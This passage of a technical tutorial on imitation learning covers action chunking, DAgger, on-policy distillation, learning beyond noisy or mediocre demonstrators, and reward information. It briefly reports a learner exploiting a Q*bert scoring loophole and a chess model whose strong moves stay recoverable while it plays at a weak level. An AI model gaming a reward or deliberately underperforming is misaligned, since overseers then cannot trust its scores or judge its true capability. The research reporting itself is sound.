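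This result covers only policies that have no memory, respond smoothly to the current state, and add at most random noise whose distribution is the same in every state. If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be $2^T$ for every kind of policy learned from the expert's demonstrations alone.

These are worst cases. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but errors there didn't grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In the example, a few recordings with some sideways drift would have revealed the right $k$.

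### Why robots plan several actions at once

Nearly all modern robot policies use action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the next observation. In many experiments this works better than choosing a new action at every step, which is surprising because chunking makes the robot slower to react to unexpected events.

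*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit of chunking to stability. A slightly wrong learned policy can amplify an error each time it reacts. If the system is stable without control, errors shrink while the robot carries out a chunk without reacting. In the two systems above, a drift left alone for 16 steps shrinks to 17% of its size in system 1 and 12% in system 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. The same reasoning suggests that chunking won't help a robot that falls over as soon as it stops correcting itself.

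Two papers from August 2026 find that a different cause matters more in practice, namely that people don't act only on what they see at the moment. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They could predict a person's action better from the camera image ten steps earlier than from the current one. If people had acted on the current image alone, the older image could not have been more informative. A natural explanation is that people take time to react to what they see.

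They then tested policies that choose one action at a time but base it on an old image. Averaged over the 90 tasks, these delayed policies succeeded at least as often as policies that used action chunking, so the robot didn't need to commit to a sequence of actions to do as well.

In some settings, delay didn't explain the whole benefit. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a chunked policy learns to predict an action from the current image, from the image one step earlier, and so on. It therefore works like a group of slightly different policies, and such groups usually generalise better than a single policy. Picking the delay at random at each step matched the performance of action chunking in all their simulated and real tasks.

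*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how the expert affects the number of actions a robot should take before observing again. The robot policies saw the last two camera frames and learned from more than 200 demonstrations per task. The best policies observed again after nearly every action when the demonstrator was a program that used only the current state, but took more actions between observations when the demonstrator also relied on the past. On a furniture assembly task, changing the demonstrator affected the best number of actions much more than reducing compounding errors with extra expert corrections did. Once the policies could see enough of the past, observing after every action was best.

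The two explanations are compatible except on one point. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped on a tool-hanging task even when the demonstrator used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that a small training set exaggerated the compounding errors there. They also note that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that keeping only its successes can make it look as if it relied on the past. For a developer with plenty of human demonstrations, their results favour a longer memory over longer chunks. But a longer memory is risky because it gives the policy more chances to copy its previous action.

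### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

All the methods so far learn from recordings made in advance. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done. Ross and colleagues define it as a loop:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. In round $i$, let a mixture of expert and learner act. At each step, the expert's action counts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's otherwise. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations.
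3. For every state that comes up, record what the expert would do there, whoever was actually in control.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the policy that did best in validation.

Retraining changes the states a policy visits, and step 4 addresses this by keeping earlier corrections in the dataset. If the program that drifted right starts drifting left after retraining, the next policy has to fit the corrections for both errors.

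The guarantee for such a policy is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is again the expected total cost. There are two changes from $T^2\varepsilon$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ now refers to the states that the learner itself visits, and one factor of $T$ gives way to $u$, which is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

The proof compares imaginary drives in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. Increasing $t$ from $0$ to $T$ goes from the expert driving the whole way to the learner doing so. Each increase of one step gives the learner one more decision. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that this decision is wrong, the change adds at most $u\varepsilon_t$ to the expected cost, because the expert takes over right afterward. Summing over all $T$ changes shows that the learner's expected cost exceeds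 the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon$.

Suppose a drive involves 1,000 decisions and the learner gets 1% of them wrong. If the expert could recover from any mistake at a cost of 3 ($u = 3$), the extra cost is at most 30. If a mistake can send the car over a cliff, where even the expert can't recover, $u$ may be as large as 1,000 and the bound is no better than $T^2\varepsilon$. DAgger teaches the learner to recover from mistakes, so it helps only where recovery is possible.

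The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies does almost as well on the states it reaches as the best single policy does on all the collected data. This holds for well-behaved loss functions and with ample data in each round. If the model can't represent a policy that handles all the collected states, $\varepsilon$ stays high however many questions the expert answers.

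### Results in two video games

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues used a track that floats in space, so a kart falls if it leaves the track. A linear rule turned a shrunken screen image into a steering angle five times a second, and a person supplied the correct angles. More recorded laps didn't improve behaviour cloning. With DAgger and one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier interactive method, which switched at random between old and new policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

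The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no training examples of what to do when Mario stood right against one, and he often got stuck there. DAgger's data included those situations, and after 20 rounds its policy covered an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,250 units long.

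Letting the expert share control in the early rounds raised this slightly, to 3,030. The expert chose half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. When the learner had full control from the second round, much of the early data showed Mario stuck in the same place. But learning was much slower when the expert's share fell by only 10% per round.

Neither game satisfied the premises of the log-loss theorem. The linear rule could hardly reproduce a person's steering exactly, and the Mario learner didn't have access to the information its expert used. So these results are consistent with the finding that cloning does well when the premises hold.

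### On-policy distillation

Ross and colleagues also tried DAgger on handwritten words, which a program read one letter at a time. Reading each letter on its own gave 82% accuracy. A program that also used the previous letter reached 83.6% when it was always given the correct one in training. Giving it its own guess for the previous letter during training raised this to 85.5%.

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that its larger teacher has written. In the on-policy version, the student writes and the teacher assesses each token:

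1. Give the student a prompt and let it write a reply.
2. Run the teacher on the student's text and read off the probability that it gives to each token.
3. Adjust the student to favour tokens that the teacher finds more probable than the student does, and to avoid those it finds less probable.
4. Repeat with new replies from the updated student.

A common loss is the average, over the student's own replies, of

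$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ln \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid x_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid x_t)\bigr].$$

Suppose a student works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 58 = 398, where the 58 should be 68. If the student gave "58" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds $\ln 60$, or about 4.1, to the loss. Since 398 is the correct sum of 340 and 58, the teacher may give it a fairly high probability, and it may add little. The loss thus shows where the reply went wrong, which a single mark for the final answer wouldn't do.

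The teacher's probabilities are also useful in ordinary distillation. Rohatgi and colleagues propose mixing a small share of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm. If the student gives zero probability to a token that the teacher gives 0.3, log loss is infinite. With a 1% share of the teacher's probability, the loss is $-\ln 0.003$, or 5.8. Mixing therefore keeps a few zero probabilities from dominating the comparison between students, though the factor of $T$ remains.

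*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) treats distillation as imitation learning in which the student typically can't represent the teacher's policy. It studies replies in which a model reasons step by step before answering. Some earlier methods with theoretical guarantees have to search over complete replies, and two plausible choices at each of 20 positions already give more than a million possible replies. The paper's method handles one position at a time, so it has only 40 choices to assess, and this advantage grows exponentially with the length of the reply.

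### What the questions cost

The kart needed only about 50 minutes of steering advice from its expert, since each of the 15 laps produced about 1,000 images at five per second. The Mario experiments used 5,000 examples in each of 20 rounds, which would take a person more than five and a half hours to label at the same rate. This was no problem in Mario because the expert was a planning program, but it could be for a surgeon or a test pilot, especially as the expert has to come back for every round.

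DAgger also requires the learner to make mistakes, and early policies make dangerous ones. This is safe in a racing game, where a kart that falls is put back in the middle of the track, but not in a real car. Shared control reduces the danger, as does HG-DAgger, a variant in which a person takes over when the robot is about to go wrong. But the learner then visits fewer of the states it would reach alone.

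Labelling the learner's states is awkward for people as well. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees what happens and adjusts. An instructor who supplies steering angles while the program drives gets no such feedback, because the car doesn't follow them. Those angles may therefore be worse than the ones the same person would choose while driving.

A language model teacher avoids much of this. It can assess a whole reply in one pass, and a bad sentence in training harms nobody. A student that sends emails or runs commands, however, needs a closed test environment. The teacher can still give bad advice in unfamiliar states. Reasoning models do worse when their context contains a wrong draft, so a teacher that reads a student's muddled reply may be less reliable than one that writes its own reply.

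Adding noise can sometimes replace repeated questions to the expert. Zhang and colleagues add small random noise to the controls while the expert is acting, so that the recordings show the expert correcting for it. They prove that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially even in systems that are unstable without control, as long as the expert keeps them stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that question the expert again. On a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger, which did worse because its early policies performed poorly. The expert stays in control throughout and doesn't have to return later, but with small noise the recordings only show how to recover from small deviations.

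### When interaction helps

If the log-loss theorem's premises hold, questioning the expert may not help. Foster and colleagues construct a task with only two candidate policies, where each step can earn up to 1 and a mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1. On this task, every method loses at least an amount proportional to $T/n$, even if it can question the expert. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate, so DAgger can't guarantee a better one on every task.

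Asking the expert further questions can still help a great deal on particular problems. In another example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action makes up for any choice at the first step. A learner with only recordings has to master the pattern, while one that can ask questions can choose badly at first and learn the simple repair in only a handful of attempts. The task has just two steps, so the benefit doesn't come from stopping errors from building up over a long horizon.

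In July 2026, Viano and colleagues developed this idea into a general account in which interaction reduces what the learner has to represent. For example, a commuter might choose between two equally good routes by an elaborate private habit. A model has to represent this habit to copy the commuter, but to do equally well it only has to represent that the routes are equally good. This information is part of the expert's value function $Q(x, a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then following the expert.

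Their method, OVI, starts from an identity closely related to the proof of DAgger's bound. The learner's total shortfall in reward is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_t(x_t,\text{expert's action}) - Q_t(x_t,\text{learner's action})\bigr],$$

where the average runs over the states that the learner visits. The learner never sees rewards, so it doesn't know $Q$. It has a set of candidate value functions, one of which is assumed to be correct, and it looks for actions with a small shortfall under whichever candidate is least favourable. OVI does this for the first step, then the second, and so on, because the states at each step depend only on the policies already chosen. At each step it asks the expert for actions in those states.

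Viano and colleagues prove that if the model can represent only the value function, any method that learns from recordings alone needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy. Some value-based methods fail even with unlimited recordings. A learner that gets as much reward as the expert by taking different actions soon reaches states that the expert never visited, and the recordings don't show what to do there.

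In simulated control tasks, learners of various sizes imitated an expert network with 64 units per layer. Methods without interaction received 10 expert demonstrations, while DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds of questions. OVI earned the highest average reward, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The theoretical guarantee is less encouraging. When the maximum total reward is fixed, the upper limit on the number of questions grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the limit by 32. Halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by 16. Fewer questions may be enough in practice, and 10 rounds showed a clear benefit on these small tasks.

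## Demonstrators who are merely adequate

Behaviour cloning and DAgger train a learner to match the expert. If the demonstrator is merely adequate, like the driver who reaches the office safely but brakes late at every light, the learner should do better than the demonstrator. Whether it can learn to do so from recordings of the demonstrator depends mostly on why the demonstrator falls short.

### Four ways to fall short

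| Demonstrator | Example | What the recordings still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random slips | Usually brakes at the right moment, but sometimes hits the wrong pedal | The right action, as the most common one in each situation |
| Is consistently mediocre | Brakes late at every light | The destination and a passable way to get there, but not the right moment to brake |
| Belongs to a mixed group | Some drivers brake well, others badly | Good driving, if something reveals which driving is good |
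| Is skilled but constrained | Controls a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only a few axes at a time | The goal and the order of the steps, but not the best movements |

The term "constrained demonstrator" for the last kind comes from *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Such a demonstrator chooses well among the actions that the interface allows, but the robot is capable of others. For example, an operator who has to switch a joystick between modes produces slow movements with pauses, although the arm could move in all directions at once. More recordings would not help a learner that copies actions, because every recording has the same pauses.

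Real demonstrators often combine several of these flaws. A driver who brakes late may also sometimes hit the wrong pedal, and a learner might avoid those slips but still copy the late braking.

### Why an imitator shouldn't be able to win

There is a simple argument that imitation can't beat the best demonstrator. Suppose three chess players find the best move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, and each supplies a third of the training data for every position. A model that imitates the data perfectly plays each move as often as the group does, so it finds the best move 60% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this in general. If $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the demonstrators' probabilities for each answer, a perfect imitator learns their average,

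$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x),$$

and its expected reward is the average of theirs. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one demonstrator is as good as the imitator, even with unlimited data.

The proof assumes that the learner picks its answers in the same proportions as the demonstrators, that every demonstrator contributes equally on every input, and that the learner's aim is to copy. Joshi and colleagues show that copying can be harder than doing well. In their example, a learner can earn the highest reward without seeing any demonstrations, but can't match a particular demonstrator's choices with any number of them.

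### Chess models that outplayed their training data

The proportions are easy to change by adjusting a language model's temperature, $\tau$, which controls how strongly it favours its most probable answers. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ usually means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. If the best move has a probability of 60% and two others have 20% each, the best move's probability rises to 82% at $\tau = 0.5$ and to 99% at $\tau = 0.2$. Near zero, the model always gives the most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote among its demonstrators.

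Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without giving them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. They limited each model's training data to games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a standard chess program.

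No model sampled at the original proportions ($\tau = 1$) beat the rating limit of its training data, as expected from the proof. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. A 450-point rating lead corresponds to scoring about 90% of the available game points. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

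The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since voting helps only when people make different mistakes. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In common positions, moves were less varied in the games of players up to 1500 than in the games of weaker players. This fits their explanation, but there were only three models, and nobody could measure diversity in the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The models may also have been too small to play much better than 1500 on any data.

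Variety isn't enough either. Suppose 55% of players fall into the same trap and 45% find the best move. A model that imitates them will play the best move 45% of the time with ordinary sampling, but almost never at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature removes scattered mistakes, but it also makes the model repeat a mistake that most players share.

### When different people know different things

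In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work with simulated experts who write about fictional people and places. In one test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had a made-up answer for everything else. At temperature zero, a model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. If 20 experts give the correct answer to a question and the other 80 spread their errors over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer comes from only about two experts. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%.

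Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so voting fails. A model can still do better than all of its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose half of all questions concern law and half cryptography. A lawyer is right about 90% of the law questions and 30% of the others, and a cryptographer is the reverse, so each is right 60% of the time. If lawyers write 80% of the texts about law and cryptographers 80% of those about cryptography, a plain imitator is right on

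$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$$

of questions, without any change in temperature. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the demonstrators no longer contribute equally on every input. In the simulations, models reached high accuracy even when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and that they mostly kept to their own fields.

A model may also combine facts when no single expert knows all of them. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which river runs through that town, the model might name the river at the person's birthplace. This requires the model to learn a general way of chaining facts.

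A combination of models trained on different demonstrators can outperform the best single model. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) fine-tunes several copies of a chess model on different players and trains a router that decides how much to use each copy. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, the combination scored 15.0 percentage points more than the original model, compared with 11.5 for the best single copy. It also did up to three points better than a plain average of the copies' weights, so part of the gain came from choosing the right copy for the position.

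When training data include ratings, a model can learn to play at a requested level. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), such a model chose the best move only 14.4% of the time when imitating the weakest players. The researchers then trained a new output layer on the model's internal activations at the highest skill level. When applied at the lowest level, this layer picked the best move 80.0% of the time. The best move could therefore usually be recovered from the activations even when the model played badly. But this took supervised training on strong play, and a developer who can't tell which players are strong would not know which games to train on.

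### Slips in long tasks

Voting works well when many demonstrators face the same situation. In a long task, early slips can keep them from ever reaching the later situations. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, calculated how much this costs. They assume a clean expert $\pi^*$ whom the learner never observes directly. At each step, the actual demonstrator follows the clean expert with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise acts according to a noise distribution $\nu$:

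$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu.$$

The learner's goal is to match the clean expert.

In a corridor of 200 doors where any wrong choice leads out of the building, a demonstrator with a 5% chance of slipping at each door would get through all 200 in about one attempt out of 28,500. Only recordings of these attempts, and of those where the slip comes at the very end, show what to do at the last door.

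The formal theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the learner's trajectories and the clean expert's, measured essentially as in the log-loss theorem for behaviour cloning. Up to a constant, the distance is at most

$$(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\;\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $H$ is the paper's symbol for the horizon, and $n$ and $|\Pi|$ are again the numbers of recordings and candidate policies. The constant $\kappa$ limits how much probability the noise puts on the candidate policies' own actions, and equals 1 if those policies are deterministic. (The informal version at the start of the paper misprints the formula, with the logarithm inside the exponent.) To keep the distance the same, the number of recordings has to grow by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$:

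| Slip rate | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 14 | 31,600 |

Slips therefore do little harm as long as the demonstrator makes no more than about one per attempt. Beyond that, the harm grows exponentially. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this growth in the worst case, even if it knows exactly how often the demonstrator slips and what the slips look like.

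The worst case occurs only if slips make the rest of the recording useless. When a driver drifts a little and steers back, the situation is closer to the earlier experiments with noisy controls, where the expert's corrections helped the learner.

### Asking a noisy expert

The exponential growth disappears if the learner acts and asks the same noisy expert what to do in the states it reaches. When the expert slips, it gives a wrong answer, but nobody has to act on it. Once the learner knows the first 199 doors, it reaches the last one on every attempt, and the expert's advice there is right at least 95% of the time. After a few attempts, the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

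Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, resembles DAgger:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Let the weighted mixture of policies make one attempt at the task.
3. Ask the noisy expert for an action in every state that came up.
4. For each candidate, calculate how probable those answers would be if the candidate were the clean expert, allowing for the known slips, and raise or lower its weight accordingly.
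5. Repeat from step 2, and finally return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

The number of rounds it needs grows at most with the square of the horizon, so a task twice as long takes up to four times as many rounds.

A variant works without knowing the slip rate or the kind of slips, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the horizon at all. It requires a clean expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and slips that don't favour any one wrong action too much. If the slip rate is $\eta$ and no action makes up more than a share $\rho$ of the slips, the expert gives the right answer with a probability of at least $1-\eta$ and any particular wrong answer with a probability of at most $\eta\rho$. The right answer is therefore the most common one as long as

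$$\eta(1+\rho) < 1.$$

An expert who chooses the wrong action 60% of the time can still teach the right one if no single wrong action accounts for more than half of the mistakes. But if all we know is that an expert turns left 60% of the time and right 40%, we can't tell which turn is the mistake.

### Tests with sums and school maths

In the first test, a small language model had to add 31 numbers, writing the remainder of the running total after division by 7 at each step. The teacher replaced its answer with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. Only 0.3% of its recordings had no errors. The model learned nothing from more than a million attempts when trained with behaviour cloning or ordinary on-policy distillation. It reached perfect accuracy when trained with a practical version of NAIL.

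The practical version differs from ordinary on-policy distillation mainly in that the student always chooses its most probable token. Sampling would add errors, and after any wrong total this teacher's advice was useless. When the teacher made no errors, plain cloning learned fastest, as the log-loss theorem would suggest. Sriraman and colleagues designed the noise to be as harmful as possible, but in some milder settings a little noise made cloning learn faster.

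The second test used the school maths problems from GSM8K. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with about a billion parameters, and the student was a smaller one that solved 9.09% of the problems before training. At a temperature of 1 the teacher solved 59.89%, and at a temperature of 4 it solved none, because its text soon turned into random characters. Cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation from the temperature-4 teacher left the student with an accuracy of zero. At least one of the two versions of NAIL raised the student above its starting level. (The main text credits only one version, while the appendix says that both worked.)

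A teacher whose complete solutions score zero can still improve a student, because raising the temperature doesn't change which token the teacher assigns the highest probability. Its output at each position therefore remains informative. A developer with access to that teacher could lower the temperature, so the result matters more for teachers whose noise nobody can turn off, such as people.

### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

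Voting and further questions won't correct the errors of a demonstrator who is consistently mediocre. One alternative is to infer the demonstrator's goal and let the learner find its own way to reach it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal by searching for a reward under which the demonstrations look nearly optimal. But if a driver always brakes late, the inferred reward tends to favour late braking.

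In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, proposed using a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network $\hat r$ to give each state a reward, so that better demonstrations get higher totals. If demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$, the loss for the pair is

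$$-\ln\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}.$$

The loss is 0.31 when the better drive has a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 2, and 1.31 when the totals are reversed. A second program then uses reinforcement learning to maximise this inferred reward. If drivers brake earlier in the better-ranked drives, the reward should favour early braking, and the program may learn to brake earlier than anyone in the recordings.

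With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. These are some of the scores:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

Extrapolating is risky. In Hero, the inferred reward was so misleading that the learner scored nothing. The rankings in these tests came from the true scores. When paid workers ranked pairs of videos instead, they got 12% to 37% of the comparisons wrong, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

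*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces a sequel, D-REX, that needs no human ranking. D-REX clones the demonstrator, adds increasing numbers of random actions to the clone, and assumes that noisier attempts are worse. It then learns a reward that rises from random behaviour to the demonstrator's and, with luck, keeps rising for behaviour that is better still. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although in Q\*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The researchers also reported only the best of three training runs, judged by true score, and a developer without access to that score couldn't tell which run was best.

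They also showed that a learner that optimizes a learned reward is sure to outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator is further below the best possible performance than errors in the reward could leave the learner. For a given accuracy of the reward, a bad demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a nearly perfect one.

D-REX is poorly suited to correcting a demonstrator's consistent bad habits, because it treats whatever becomes rarer with added noise as something the demonstrator wanted. If a driver consistently brakes late, the late braking is most regular in the drives without noise, so D-REX would probably reward it, and the learner might brake even later.

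### Doing the task without the joystick

A constrained demonstrator still reaches the right goal, so a learner can use the recordings to learn the goal and how to measure progress toward it, and ignore the actions. Li and colleagues train a network to estimate how close each state is to the goal. A state $m$ steps before the end of a demonstration gets a value of $\delta^m$, with $\delta$ slightly below 1, and the robot's reward for a movement is the increase in this value.

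Earlier methods of this kind gave a value near zero to any state that the demonstrator never visited, so they treated a shortcut as a mistake. Li and colleagues fill in those values instead. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 100 steps before the goal and rejoins it ten steps later at a point 20 steps before the goal. The states in between then count as 92 steps away, 84 steps away and so on. The shortcut earns the same total reward for progress in 10 steps as the demonstrated path does in 80, and because later rewards count for less, the robot learns to prefer the shortcut. The method fills in values only between states where the network's estimates are reliable, which it judges by how much they vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

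With behaviour cloning, a real robot arm took 100 seconds to pick up an object and place it elsewhere; with this approach, it took 12. The approach assumes that the demonstrator's detours come from the interface. If an operator took the long way round to avoid a glass of water, the recordings alone might not show that the detour was deliberate.

### Learning from retries and critiques

Recordings from mixed-quality demonstrators usually contain good and bad moments within the same attempt. Many earlier methods assume that progress rises steadily through a successful recording, so they rate a fumbled grasp halfway through as highly as a clean one. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the moments when a human operator notices a mistake and begins to correct it, which people can easily mark.

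Their method, ReTVL, trains a model to estimate a value between 0 and 1 for each moment of a recording. Away from the marked moments, it learns ordinary progress. Around each mark, it learns that the situation was better shortly before and became better again shortly after. The policy then learns by behaviour cloning, with a weight for each short sequence of actions that depends on how much the sequence raised the value. If $r$ is the change in value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of such changes in the dataset, the weight is

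$$\frac{r-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},$$

cut off at 0 and 1.

With $\mu = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.03$, a clean grasp that raises the value from 0.40 to 0.46 gets a weight of 0.83. A fumble that lowers it from 0.40 to 0.34 gets a weight of 0, so the policy doesn't copy it. If the model had assumed steady progress, the fumble would have raised the value by about 0.02, the average, and received a weight of 0.5. The movement that corrects the fumble raises the value again, so the policy still learns how to recover.

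Qin and colleagues trained the value model on 30 annotated recordings per task, then used it to weight between 80 and 200 others. They tried each resulting policy 20 times on a real robot arm:

| Task | Plain cloning | Weights from steady progress | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
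| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

With 20 trials, the result for a single task could easily be off by 15 points or more, but the order was the same on all four tasks. The policy improves by leaving out mistakes the operators themselves noticed, so this doesn't show that it can outperform them at their best.

Critiques can carry more information than a single weight. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) label every recorded action with a short text that states how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and which way to move instead. They train a language model to produce these texts from a state and an action, then train the policy to choose actions that would receive the same critique as the expert's. On eight simulated tasks, this beat methods that reduce the quality of an action to one number. But the method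 needs a small set of expert demonstrations and a program that writes the training texts using task-specific rules, such as how far the gripper is from the object, and both have to come from someone who already knows what good behaviour looks like.

### A habit that every demonstrator shares

Suppose every driver in a town brakes late. This may be a fault, or it may be right for that town because drivers there follow so closely that early braking causes collisions. The recordings could be identical in both cases. Any algorithm that uses only the recordings, however many there are, will then return the same policy in both cases, and that policy will be wrong in one of them.

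A majority vote would always choose late braking, and NAIL would treat it as the clean expert's behaviour. ReTVL would have no retries to learn from, because nobody in the town sees anything to correct. Rankings would help only if some drives showed earlier braking than others and the person ranking them preferred those drives. Brown, Goo and Niekum cite proofs that behaviour alone can't determine the demonstrator's reward, whether or not the demonstrator acts optimally. For example, a driver who brakes late may enjoy hard braking or misjudge distances.

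The missing information can come from an assumption about the task. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) rewards a learner for visiting unfamiliar states as well as for imitating the expert. The researchers acknowledge that its success beyond the demonstrations depends partly on tasks where seeking novelty improves performance. That is true of many video games, but it would be a bad assumption for driving.

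The information can also come from the consequences of the learner's own actions. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives a learner the task's true reward and recordings of the states an expert passed through. The learner follows the expert where that seems useful and relies on its own experience where it can do better. It obtained up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learner without an expert, and could surpass suboptimal experts. A second version handles an expert whose available actions differ from the learner's, for example one who moves only horizontally and vertically while the learner moves only diagonally. This version looks for states that both can reach, and it learned up to 64% faster than the methods it was compared with.

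## Rewards: being scored instead of being told the answer

A reward is a number that scores what the learner did without showing what it should have done. Suppose a model answers that 17 × 24 is 398. The label "408" gives the right answer, while a reward of 0 rules out only 398. Researchers call labels instructive feedback and rewards evaluative feedback. Even after a high reward, the learner has to try other actions to find out whether one of them would earn more.

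But a reward doesn't limit the learner to a demonstrator's habits. A learner rewarded for smooth, safe drives can learn to brake well even if every driver in the recordings brakes late.

### A lock with ten switches

Imagine a lock with ten switches, each of which can be up or down. Only one of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings opens it. Someone who watches the owner open it once learns all ten positions, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who tries settings at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its pass/fail result carries on average

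$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For $p = 1/1{,}024$ this is about 0.011 bits, so one demonstration carries as much information as roughly 900 random attempts. A pass/fail result carries the most, 1 bit, when half of all attempts succeed.

The lock shows two difficulties of learning from rewards. One is exploration, because until an attempt succeeds, the learner can't tell a promising setting from a hopeless one. The other is credit assignment, which means working out which of many actions led to a good or bad result. An attempt with nine switches right gets the same 0 as an attempt with none right.

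More detailed rewards would help with both. If each switch had a light that showed whether it was right, a single attempt would reveal the correct setting, because a switch that is wrong in one position must be right in the other. A display that showed only the number of correct switches would also help. The learner could flip one switch at a time, watch the number change, and know the correct setting after at most ten attempts.

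A good starting policy also helps. A learner that already gets each switch right 90% of the time opens the lock on $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of its attempts, and each result carries 0.93 bits. An untrained language model faces a far harder problem than the lock. If it gives 100,000 possible next tokens equal probability, seeing the correct one provides 16.6 bits, while a pass/fail mark on a random guess provides about 0.0002 bits. Developers therefore teach models language by prediction and add rewards afterwards.

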